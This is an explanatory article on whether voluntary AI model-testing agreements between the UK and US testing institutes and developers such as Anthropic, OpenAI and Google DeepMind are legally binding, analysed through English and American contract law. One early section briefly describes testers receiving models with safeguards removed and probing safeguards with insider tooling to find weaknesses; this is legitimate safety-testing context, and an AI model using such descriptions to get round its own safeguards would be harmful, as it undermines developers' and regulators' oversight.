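# The Legal Status of Voluntary AI Testing Agreements Between Governments and Developers

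## The agreements and the bodies that sign them

Under a voluntary AI testing agreement, a company lets a government body test its AI models although no law requires the company to do so. The first agreements date from late 2023. They cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, in which government researchers check a model for abilities that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network before the developer releases it to customers or the public. The testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States.

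Ministers, agencies and companies use the terms "agreement", "partnership" and "memorandum of understanding" inconsistently for these arrangements. Whether anyone has taken on a legal duty depends on who the parties are, what they exchange and what kind of document they signed, and the name does not settle it.

### Two institutes without powers of compulsion

AISI is a research body inside the British government. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, the government wanted the new name to reflect a focus on risks such as AI help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud, and the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has no existence separate from the department that houses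 it, which has since changed. In April 2026 it was still under the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* records that the Prime Minister moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office in July.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Capacity Media reported in *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* that the administration also gave it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating AI capabilities that may threaten national security.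 By late October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. TechRadar explained in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* that an executive order of late September had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The body announced its 2026 agreements under the name CAISI.

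CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026). In May 2026 it still lacked permanent legal standing, and the bills that would have given it a statutory basis had not passed, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A commerce secretary can therefore rename, redirect and presumably close the office that developers sign with. Chris Fall, the director who announced the May agreements, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. Two former officials told AP that White House officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

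Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. In September 2026, AISI said in a published letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. According to press reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan, who has no statutory power to demand models, added in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

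### What the testers receive

A developer's basic contribution is access to a model before its release, but some tests require more. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters that block such requests or the answers to them. Testing a model with these safeguards in place shows how well they hold up, but may reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore also supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. In the United States, developers "frequently provide" CAISI with such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* (May 2026).

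In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI credited Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. With these, testers can attack a safeguard knowing how it works, find weaknesses that might take an outsider much longer to find, and report them for the developer to fix. AISI's specialists in this work come from adversarial machine learning, the study of how hostile inputs make AI systems fail.

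This list matters legally because an unreleased model is a commercial secret, and a model without safeguards is also dangerous in the wrong hands. A developer therefore has strong reasons to want binding promises of secrecy from the testers, even if it has made no binding promise to supply anything. The obligations could well be lopsided, with firm rules on what happens to a model once testers have it but only a statement of intent about whether they get it.

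### The agreements in date order

- **November 2023, Bletchley Park.** At the AI Safety Summit in England, a group of governments, the British and American among them, reached an understanding with leading AI companies that governments would take part in testing new models before and after release. The summit's chair recorded it in a statement; the companies did not sign individual agreements there.
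- **August 2024, US AI Safety Institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI.** Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding, which set a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The announcement is NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, of 29 August.
- **February 2025, UK government with Anthropic.** This memorandum covers the economic opportunities of AI as well as its responsible development and deployment. The government described it, in the statement that Computer Weekly quoted, as the work of its new Sovereign AI unit.
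- **July 2025, UK government with OpenAI.** The parties planned more joint security research and possible investment in infrastructure such as data centres, and OpenAI was to share technical information with AISI, according to CNA's *OpenAI and UK sign new AI agreement to boost security, infrastructure*.
- **December 2025, UK government with Google DeepMind.** Alongside a broad partnership with the technology department came a separate research memorandum with AISI, which AISI announced in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. It provides for shared data and ideas and for joint publications.
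- **5 May 2026, CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.** These agreements cover evaluations before release and targeted research.
- **5 May 2026, AISI with Microsoft.** The subject is methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, plus research on how conversational systems deal with users in sensitive contexts, as AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes it.

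The British and American agreements cover different things. The 2024 American memoranda are about access to models and research on their risks. The British ones with Anthropic and OpenAI are partly industrial policy, and testing is one of several subjects. The research memorandum with Google DeepMind is narrower, but its first topics are monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misalignment and studying AI's effect on economic activity, neither of which is a promise to submit models for testing. AISI said the memorandum built on existing work with the company on frontier model testing, within a collaboration already two years old. The testing of Google's models in Britain must therefore have started under an earlier arrangement. Reuters also reported that AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic "and others" to evaluate their models, so there are probably more agreements than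 have been announced.

On 25 May 2026 Narayan and an Australian minister, Andrew Charlton, signed a memorandum between AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* lists the memorandum's contents: shared information on frontier capabilities, joint work on good practice in evaluation, and possible staff exchanges. Both parties are governments, so the memorandum is not a testing agreement and gives neither institute a model to test. How much AISI can tell the Australian institute about a particular model will depend on what AISI has promised that model's developer.

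### What the American announcements disclosed

In August 2024 NIST said that, in addition to the access arrangements, the institute and the companies would jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST linked this work to Biden's executive order and to developers' voluntary commitments to his administration. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

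In its May 2026 announcement, NIST instead emphasised national security and the state of international AI competition. It said that it had renegotiated the "previously announced partnerships" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not name the partners. A spokesperson told Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Neither the announcement nor the article says when or which terms changed, so the 2024 terms may no longer reflect what the two companies have agreed with the US government.

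NIST also said that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The count is not limited to pre-release tests, since the preceding sentence in the announcement also covers assessments after release and other research. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations depended on a developer's consent. CAISI can test some models without an agreement, and it has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which anyone can download.

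The agreements support testing in classified environments, which presumably lets testers use secret questions and data. Evaluators from across government may take part, and many of them give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to deal with national security concerns about AI. A company that gives CAISI access may therefore be showing its model to officials from agencies that NIST did not name. NIST added that the agreements were drafted with the flexibility to respond quickly as AI advances. That suits engineers, but flexible terms make it harder to show later that somebody broke them.

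By June 2026 White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments and to take down the May announcement while the White House carried out a new executive order on AI testing, according to unnamed people cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same people said CAISI was still evaluating models internally. Removing a press release does not by itself end the agreement it announced, so the reported instruction is at best weak evidence that the agreements had lapsed.

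### The kinds of document involved

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed document that records what the parties intend to do. Some MOUs are contracts, meaning agreements that a court will enforce, but the title alone does not determine this. An access agreement sets out how testers reach a model, what they may do with it and what they must keep secret, and it may be made under an MOU. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a party to reveal specified information. The same parties can sign all three, so a loosely worded MOU may accompany an enforceable NDA.

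A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a form of agreement, unique to the United States, in which a federal laboratory and an outside party agree to do research together under 15 U.S.C. 3710a. CAISI has had a CRADA since February 2025 with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. In October 2026 the partnership produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measure how much a model helps with work that could be used for good or harm. According to a Scale executive quoted in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale contributed experience in building evaluations, while the government contributed knowledge of the risks and chose chemistry as the subject.

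A political commitment is a public promise by a company or government that is not meant to be enforceable in court. For example, the heads of several AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026 on internal model evaluations, outside audits and board oversight. AP found that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The White House had finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials had not released it.

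These categories are hard to apply to a real agreement. NIST announced that it would carry out pre-deployment evaluations under its agreements with Microsoft and the other two companies. Microsoft's account, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), describes "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models" but does not mention when the testing would happen, and is mostly about developing shared methods, datasets and workflows. If Microsoft released its next model without showing it to CAISI first, nobody could tell from the two announcements whether it had broken a contract, failed to meet an expectation, or done nothing that the agreement rules out. For this agreement and every other on the list, a lawyer would ask who promised what, to whom, and whether a court could enforce it.

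## What makes an agreement with a government a contract

A government can make contracts much as a company can, and courts mostly apply the same tests to both. An English court requires offer and acceptance, consideration, certainty, and an intention to create legal relations. A US federal court requires mutual intent to contract, offer and acceptance, consideration, and an official with actual authority to bind the government. If any required element is missing, the agreement is not a contract, however formal the document looks.

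To see what each element does, suppose a developer and a government testing institute sign a short document containing this sentence: "The developer will give the institute access to each new frontier model 14 days before release."

### Offer, acceptance and consideration in English law

An offer is a proposal that becomes binding if the other side accepts it. Two signatures on one document normally show that an offer was made and accepted, but people can also reach agreement much less formally. In February 2025 Coupang, a South Korean online retailer with a streaming service, emailed the broadcaster DAZN a proposal to show football's Club World Cup. The email listed the competition, the rights, the territory, the degree of exclusivity and a price of $1.7 million. DAZN replied a few days later that it would accept the offer and start drafting a contract. The next day its negotiator reported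 a $3.5 million offer from someone else, and DAZN later denied that it had any contract with Coupang.

In *DAZN Limited v Coupang Corp* (2025), the Court of Appeal upheld a judge's ruling that two emails had made a contract, although both sides had expected a formal document to follow. Lord Justice Popplewell added that courts can also consider messages sent after the supposed agreement, which are powerful evidence of a binding deal if they show that the parties thought they had one. A minister and a chief executive could in principle make a binding agreement on access to a model by email, without a memorandum. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Text like the world is watching* advises that parties who want to be bound only by a signed contract must say so.

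Consideration is what each side gives or promises in exchange for the other's promise. English courts do not ask whether the exchange is fair. In Chappell v Nestlé (1960), the House of Lords, then the highest court, treated three chocolate wrappers as part of the price of a record, even though Nestlé threw the wrappers away. But each side must give or promise something. If a developer promises access to a model in return for nothing, it is promising a gift, and an English court will enforce that promise only if the developer made it in a deed, a document signed with special formalities.

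The 14-day clause has this weakness when it stands alone, because the institute promises nothing in it. A public body also does not normally provide good consideration by doing what the law already requires of it. The House of Lords considered this point in Glasbrook v Glamorgan County Council (1925). During a coal strike, a mine manager insisted on having police stationed at the colliery, which the local superintendent thought unnecessary. The company promised to pay for them but later refused. The council won because the police had supplied more than their duty required. No statute requires AISI to write a test report for a developer, so a promise to write one ought to count as good consideration.

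### Certainty and agreements to agree

A court can enforce a promise only if it can tell what would count as keeping it. In May & Butcher v The King, one of the best-known cases on this, a firm agreed to buy surplus tents from the Crown at a price that "shall be agreed upon from time to time". The parties never agreed on a price, and the House of Lords held that they had no contract.

Courts have since become more willing to enforce an agreement that is missing a term. KSY, a juice supplier, agreed in 2018 to sell Citrosuco a nominal 3,600 tonnes of an orange by-product over three years. They fixed the price for one-third of this and left the rest at an "open price to be fixed" by the December before each year's deliveries. Citrosuco's need for the product fell, the companies never agreed on a further price, and Citrosuco argued that the open-price part had never been binding. A High Court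 judge accepted this argument, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him and held the whole contract enforceable, according to Lewis Silkin's *Court of Appeal deals with price less contract* (2025).

In the Court of Appeal's judgment in *KSY Juice Blends UK Limited v Citrosuco GMBH* (2025), Lord Justice Zacaroli set out ten principles from an earlier case. If no contract exists yet, words such as "to be agreed" about an essential term will probably prevent one from forming. Once a contract exists, judges try to preserve it, and may imply an obligation to do what is reasonable. They are more willing to do so if the parties know the trade, have behaved as though they had a binding contract, or have invested money relying on a long relationship.

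Courts are much less willing to enforce an agreement to negotiate. In Walford v Miles (1992), the owners of a photographic processing business promised prospective buyers that they would stop dealing with anyone else, then sold to another bidder. The House of Lords held that a bare duty to negotiate in good faith is too uncertain to enforce. Negotiators may pursue their own interests and walk away, and a court cannot tell a proper reason for leaving from an improper one.

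The Court of Appeal applied Walford in Barbudev v Eurocom (2012). In connection with the sale of a company, Barbudev received a side letter offering him the chance to invest in the purchaser. The letter provided for an investment of at least €1.65 million in return for a package that included 10 per cent of the shares, as quoted in Mondaq's *Barbudev v (1) Eurocom Cable Management Bulgaria EOOD & others*. But it offered only an "opportunity to invest" on terms the parties had still to agree. The judges held that this was not the language of a binding commitment and that the commercial setting could not make it one, according to the Law Gazette's *Intention to create legal relationship*.

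In the invented clause, "14 days" is precise and "release" is probably clear enough. "Frontier model" would need a definition, or at least some evidence of which models the parties had in mind. "Access" is the hardest word to interpret, because it could mean an ordinary account with the usual safeguards, a version with the safeguards removed, or a copy of the model itself, and a judge would have no market to consult to decide how much access is reasonable. If an institute had already tested several of the developer's models, a court might well read the clause as a promise of the same access as before. A new institute would have no earlier access to rely on. If the document left the form of access to a later agreement, the clause would begin to resemble Barbudev's side letter.

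### Intention to create legal relations

People make many promises that they don't expect a court to enforce, so English law asks whether the parties intended their agreement to be legally binding. In a commercial setting, the courts presume that they did, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) describes the burden on a party who denies it as heavy. The claimant must still prove that there was an agreement, since the Court of Appeal noted in the DAZN case that whoever asserts that the parties concluded a contract has to establish it.

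The parties can displace the presumption by stating that their agreement is not legally binding. LawTeacher's *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (2018) summarises a case in which an English company made an American company its sole agent for selling paper goods in the United States in 1913. A clause in their written agreement said that it was not a formal or legal agreement but an "honourable pledge" between business partners. After the relationship broke down, the English company refused some orders and the American company sued. In *Rose and Frank Co v J R Crompton and Bros Ltd* (1924), the House of Lords gave effect to the clause. A party that breaks such a pledge may lose its reputation for honourable dealing, but the other party cannot recover anything in court for the breach.

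Each order that the English company had already accepted could be a contract of its own, even though the agency agreement was not. Testing could work the same way, with an unenforceable memorandum and a separate binding access agreement for each model.

Where the document contains no such clause, a court has to work out what the parties intended. The UK Supreme Court's *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller GmbH & Company KG* (2010) states that the test is objective and depends on what the parties communicated to each other "by words or conduct", not on what they privately thought. RTS had agreed to build and install production lines at Müller's plant in Market Drayton for £1,682,000. The companies started under a four-week letter of intent, which they extended until late May 2005 while their staff negotiated a full contract. Under the draft, the contract would take effect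 only when each side had signed a copy and exchanged it with the other, which they never did. RTS carried on working after the letter expired.

The trial judge found that the companies had a contract on limited terms, and the Court of Appeal found that they had none. The Supreme Court held that they had a contract on almost all the terms in the draft. By late August the two companies had agreed essentially all the terms, RTS had done substantial work, and they had negotiated a variation, which implied that a contract already existed. This conduct waived the requirement of signature.

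The case matters for testing agreements because AISI and CAISI have been testing models for years, and the Supreme Court said that performance by both sides is a "very relevant factor" in favour of a contract. It also said that performance is not conclusive, and that courts will not lightly find that parties have waived an understanding that nothing binds them before they sign. Performance is also weaker evidence here than it was for RTS. RTS would not have installed a £1.7 million production line as a favour, whereas a developer may have good reasons to let the government test one model without being obliged to provide the next.

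A developer might also question whether the commercial presumption applies. The courts developed it for people who buy and sell things, and a company that lets a ministry's researchers look for dangerous capabilities in its models is arguably helping with public policy. This argument has some force where the document consists of shared aims, but much less where it contains detailed terms on secrecy or ownership, which commercial parties normally expect to enforce.

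### Why the title "memorandum" decides nothing

The paper agreement in Rose and Frank was a memorandum, according to the headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Rose & Frank & Co. v. Crompton & Bros., Ltd., and Brittains* (1923). The claim failed because of the honour clause, not because the agreement was called a memorandum. Other memoranda have made their signatories liable for large sums.

In May 2022 three investors signed a six-page "Memorandum of Understanding" with RiverRock, a finance firm that needed cash, and one of its backers. Under the memorandum, the investors paid in €3 million and could ask for it back if RiverRock failed to reach a deal with a creditor within sixty days. RiverRock missed the deadline, and the investors asked for their money. RiverRock replied that the investors' duty to pay had been legally binding but its own duty to repay was not. In support, it could cite the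 memorandum's title, the plan for fuller documents later, and the words "SUBJECT TO CONTRACT" on every page but the first.

In *Jean-Daniel Cohen & Ors v RiverRock European Capital Partners LLP & Anor* (2025), a High Court judge held without a trial that the repayment terms in a memorandum were binding, because the memorandum said it was legally binding and the terms were complete enough to work without any further document. The judge accepted that some parts of a written agreement may bind while others do not, so a court may have to go through a memorandum clause by clause. The word "will" does not always create an obligation. In a sentence about promissory notes that were to support the loan, the judge read "will be" as a description of what the parties expected to happen, not as a duty to sign any notes.

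In Sundorne v Geminor (2024), two companies had signed a memorandum about bidding together for a council's waste contract but never concluded the formal consortium agreement meant to replace it. Moore Barlow's *Lessons from Sundorne Products v Geminor* notes that the memorandum did not state that it was non-binding, and treats the case as a reminder that such documents can create legal obligations. According to a commentary on the legal database Lexis+ UK, a document's heading may influence a court's assessment but is not conclusive.

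### The American test and the need for actual authority

In US law, any agreement with the government can be a contract, whatever its name, if it meets three requirements: mutual intent to contract, including an offer and an acceptance; consideration; and a government representative with actual authority. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most contract claims against the US government, set out these requirements in *Trauma Service Group v United States* (1997), a dispute over a memorandum, and repeated the rule in *Industrial Door v United States* (2006).

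The first requirement covers most of what English lawyers discuss under intention and certainty. In Industrial Door, a contractor claimed that an August letter recorded a settlement with the government. The lower court found no mutual intent because the supposed offer was ambiguous. Formalities can also matter. In a decision reproduced on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, a company claimed that an Army official had orally accepted its written offer. The company lost because a contract for that purchase had to be in writing.

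An express disclaimer can also prevent an agreement from being a contract in the United States. The Department of Homeland Security had a "blanket purchase agreement" with the McLeod Group, under which it could order services when it wanted them. When the orders stopped, the company sued, alleging bad faith. According to the Govconlaw Blog, the agreement included an express term that it was not a contract and committed no funds. The trial court treated it as a framework, with a contract arising only when the department placed an order, and the Federal Circuit affirmed in December 2020. Like RiverRock's "memorandum", which was a contract, McLeod's "agreement" had a title that did not reflect its legal status.

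Actual authority is the element with no close equivalent in English law. A private company that lets an employee appear to have authority will usually have to honour what the employee signs, but the US government is bound only if the official actually had authority. The leading case is Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill (1947). Local agents of a government insurer told farmers in Idaho that it would cover spring wheat sown on fields where winter wheat had failed. Drought destroyed the crop, and the insurer refused to pay because its published regulations excluded reseeded wheat of this kind. The Supreme Court sided with the insurer. It held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his powers, even if the official did not know their limits.

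The same rule applies to a contract proved from conduct, which American lawyers call an implied-in-fact contract. Years of dealing with people who speak for an agency are not enough if none of them can commit it. In Panther Brands v United States (2019), a motor-racing business claimed to have such a contract with the National Guard, which had sponsored its cars for several years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court of Federal Claims Provides Guidance on Implied-in-Fact Contracts* explains that an advertising company was responsible for finding a team for the next season, but the Guard's contracting officer had final approval.

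The legal force of a testing agreement therefore depends partly on who signed it and where that person's authority came from. For a CRADA, a statute covers this. For any other document, a developer would want to see the statute or delegation that gives the signatory authority, and an agency announcement is not a substitute. English law is less strict, and an official whom a department has presented as its agent can generally bind the Crown even if he has exceeded his instructions. Because AISI is part of a department, its contracts are contracts of the Crown.

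### Limits on binding a government's future conduct

A government that makes a contract keeps its other powers, and may later need to use them in a way that conflicts with what it promised. English and American courts deal with this differently.

The English rule is named after a Swedish ship, the Amphitrite. During the First World War, its owners obtained an assurance from the British legation in Stockholm that the ship would be free to leave a British port if it brought an approved cargo. The ship sailed on that basis, but the authorities refused to let it leave. In Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King (1921), Mr Justice Rowlatt held that the owners had no enforceable contract. He said the government could bind itself by a commercial contract but could not promise away its freedom to act as the country's needs required. Later judges have been wary of the rule because the government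 could use it to defend almost any broken promise. Lord Denning, then a High Court judge, said in Robertson v Minister of Pensions (1948) that the defence had limited scope.

Under the American sovereign acts doctrine, the contract stands, but the government has a defence if a public and general act prevented it from performing. In Horowitz v United States (1925), a buyer of silk from the Ordnance Department received it late, after its price had fallen, because the government's railway administration had embargoed silk shipments by freight. The Supreme Court held that the United States as a contractor was not liable for what it had done as a sovereign. The defence failed in United States v Winstar (1996). Regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished the treatment. The court held the government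 liable for breach.

These rules matter for the government's promises, but do little to help a developer escape its own promise of access. Suppose that CAISI had contracted to publish a joint report with a developer, and that White House officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, as they reportedly did in 2026. An order to every agency to withhold such material on security grounds would look like a sovereign act, while an instruction to CAISI alone would look more like the government breaking its own contract. In England, a court would almost certainly not enforce a minister's promise to a developer never to regulate its models.

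### The 14-day clause in three versions

**(a) With a disclaimer.** The developer and the institute sign a document that contains the clause and a statement that the document is not legally binding. In English law they have no contract, because they did not intend to create legal relations. Rose and Frank is direct authority for this, and it does not matter that the clause is precise or that the institute offers something valuable in return. In US law mutual intent is missing, as it was in the McLeod Group's case. If the developer then gave the institute 14 days with each of its next five models, it would probably still be free to refuse access to the sixth, although the institute might invoke estoppel, a doctrine that sometimes protects people who have relied on a promise. If the disclaimer covered everything except confidentiality, the secrecy terms could bind while the access clause did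 not.

**(b) With "may" or "will explore".** This version has no disclaimer, but it says only that the developer "may give" access. The developer has promised nothing, because it can refuse without breaking the agreement's terms. Lawyers call such a promise illusory, and under both systems it is not consideration for the institute's side of the bargain. If other clauses make the document a contract, this one adds no duty to it.

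A developer that "will explore giving access" has at least undertaken to do something, but the phrase does not specify what. One meeting might be enough, and a developer that declined after ten meetings would still have kept its promise. An English court would probably treat the phrase like the promise to negotiate in Walford and find it too uncertain to enforce. An American court would likely find the offer too indefinite to show mutual intent. In both countries, the soft wording would also count as evidence that neither party meant to be bound.

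**(c) In exchange for secrecy and a report.** The developer "will give" access 14 days before release, the institute promises to keep what it learns secret and to deliver a test report, and the document has no disclaimer. In English law this is probably a contract. The signatures show offer and acceptance, and each side gives something for the other's promise. The report is safer consideration than the promise of secrecy, because the law may already oblige officials to protect some of the developer's secrets. A court would presume an intention to be bound, and "the developer will give" names the party who has to act, unlike "will be" in RiverRock's memorandum. The main weakness is that the terms may be too vague. A court is much more likely to uphold the clause if the parties have defined "access" and "frontier model", or have a history of testing that shows what they meant.

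In US law, the same document is a contract if the official who signed it had actual authority. If the official lacked that authority and nobody who had it later ratified the agreement, the government is not bound by its promises of secrecy and a report, and the developer has received nothing enforceable in return for its own promise. The developer therefore has the most reason to check the official's authority, since it will have relied on that authority when handing over an unreleased model.

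Even version (c) obliges the developer only to provide access. The developer could give the institute the model on time, receive a report with many warnings, and release the model on the fourteenth day without breaking the contract.

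## What the published memoranda commit each side to

The British government has published memoranda with three developers whose frontier models AISI tests: Anthropic (signed on 13 February 2025), OpenAI (published on 21 July 2025) and Google DeepMind (published on 11 December 2025). The technology secretary of the day signed each one for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed AISI. None of them contains a promise as definite as the hypothetical one of access 14 days before release.

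In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with the three companies. Narayan, the AI minister, named none and answered that the "full details" of the agreements were on the government's website, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary questions. If he was right, the memoranda have no unpublished annexes, and any commitments must be in the published wording.

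### The clauses on testing and technical exchange

Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns the use of AI in public services and the economy. In the one sentence that deals with AISI, DSIT and Anthropic agree that they "will continue their research collaboration" into what AI systems can do and what security risks they bring, and will work together to reduce those risks. They are therefore promising to keep doing what they were already doing, which the memorandum does not describe. The sentence does not mention testing models, giving AISI access to them, or the timing of releases. If Anthropic stopped submitting models and its researchers only wrote one paper a year with AISI, the company could still plausibly claim to be continuing a research collaboration.

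Under the section on technical information exchange in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks. That collaboration "may include" expanding the company's existing partnership with AISI. The possibilities listed are a new programme for sharing technical information, work to spread knowledge of models' capabilities and risks across government, joint safety research, and the development of safeguards. OpenAI could decline every item without departing from the text, as long as it collaborated with the government in some way. OpenAI announced, in firmer terms than the clause, that the memorandum "will include" technical information exchange.

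DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) comes closest to promising access. Google DeepMind "will deepen" its work with AISI by exchanging more technical information about frontier capabilities and their effects, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The partnership will also advance joint research, "with Google DeepMind providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models".

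The clause does not make clear what Google has to deliver. It names no model and no date. "Priority" presumably means ahead of somebody, which could be other governments, outside researchers or paying customers, but only access ahead of customers would amount to testing before release. "Technical access" is as vague as "access" was in the invented clause. The grammar also weakens the commitment, because the subject of "will" is the partnership and Google's own part comes in a trailing phrase. The memorandum is more specific elsewhere. British scientists will get priority access to the company's latest scientific tools, and the text names four of them.

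None of the three memoranda mentions pre-deployment testing. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with major developers. If a developer has promised this access in writing, the promise is in another document.

### The general terms

The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda each end with two sentences on their legal effect. Google DeepMind's has a fuller set of general terms.

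| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, "not legally binding" | Voluntary, "not legally binding" | Voluntary, "not legally binding" |
| Duration | Nothing | Nothing | 36 months from the last signature |
| Parties | Anthropic and DSIT | OpenAI and DSIT | Google LLC and the Secretary of State, for the Crown |
| Money | Nothing | Nothing | No financial commitments |
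| Procurement | No effect on future decisions | No effect on future decisions | No advantage or disadvantage in any competition |
| Personal data | Privacy as a general principle | Nothing | Compliance with data protection law, and a data sharing agreement first |
| Notice and termination | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Disputes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Publication of test results | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

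In the third memorandum, "Google DeepMind" means Google LLC, although Demis Hassabis signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind. On the British side, the Secretary of State acts on behalf of the Crown. The Prime Minister moved AISI out of the department that had signed and into the Cabinet Office in July 2026, but the Crown presumably remained the party.

If the last signature came at about the time of publication, the 36 months end in December 2028. The period mainly sets a date after which neither side can complain, even politically, that the other has lost interest. It does not oblige Google to do anything before then. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda have no end date, so cooperation under them could gradually stop without anyone announcing it.

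Some of the gaps in the table are unsurprising. A party needs a notice period to leave a binding agreement properly, but has little use for one if it can stop performing at any time. An arbitration clause would be odd where neither side has a legal claim to bring.

The memoranda's non-binding status is a weaker explanation for their lack of terms on publication. A non-binding document can still record whether AISI may publish its findings, who sees a draft first, and whether the developer may object, and both sides need shared expectations on these points before testing begins. The memoranda also have no terms on keeping a model confidential or on who bears the loss if it leaks. AISI's separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind provides for joint publications, but AISI did not include the memorandum's text in its announcement, so readers cannot check what the clause covers or whether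 the memorandum is binding.

### Applying the contract test

None of the three memoranda is a contract in English law. Each expressly states that it is not legally binding, and a court would give effect to that statement, as the House of Lords did to the "honourable pledge" in Rose and Frank. The judge in the RiverRock case could enforce parts of a memorandum because the parties had written that it was binding, but here each disclaimer covers the whole document. The Google DeepMind memorandum uses "shall" in its terms on data, but the word creates no contractual duty.

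The memoranda would be hard to enforce even without the disclaimers. The government promises very little. It will "collaborate" and "explore", but the Google DeepMind memorandum expressly excludes money and any advantage in procurement, the two things a company would most obviously want from a government. A court might therefore struggle to find consideration for the promise of access. It would also struggle to find the terms certain enough, because "priority technical access" leaves out almost everything a judge would need to know to decide whether Google had provided it.

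The Google DeepMind memorandum also commits the company to supporting the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, a 2025 understanding between the two governments on science and technology. According to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), Narayan confirmed in January 2026 that the deal creates no legally binding obligations either, so this commitment adds no legal weight.

Years of testing are unlikely to have turned a memorandum into a contract in the way that conduct created one between RTS and Müller, because voluntarily submitting models is what one would expect of a developer under a voluntary memorandum. The government would also have trouble arguing otherwise, at least against OpenAI, because Narayan told Parliament in September 2025 that the OpenAI memorandum was "voluntary and non-binding" (Parallel Parliament, *OpenAI*, 2025).

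### "Without prejudice to any binding agreements"

The disclaimers in the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda continue with the words "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which means that the memoranda do not affect any binding agreements. The phrase "without prejudice" has a different meaning on settlement letters, where lawyers use it to stop the other side from using the letters in court.

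If Anthropic had signed an NDA with AISI in 2024, the "without prejudice" clause would block any argument that the looser memorandum the company signed a year later replaced the NDA and ended the duty of secrecy. Google DeepMind's version covers "existing or future" binding agreements, so it also protects contracts signed after the memorandum. If AISI and Google later made an enforceable access agreement, neither could cite the memorandum as proof that their dealings were never meant to be binding.

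The clause does not prove that any binding agreement exists, because "any" includes the possibility of none. The words also look like standard drafting. The same wording appears in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), under which the parties may explore research with AISI but need not, and in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), with a company that makes synthetic voices. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) contains a ministerial list of five companies with AI memoranda, which adds the model developer Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA to the three discussed here.

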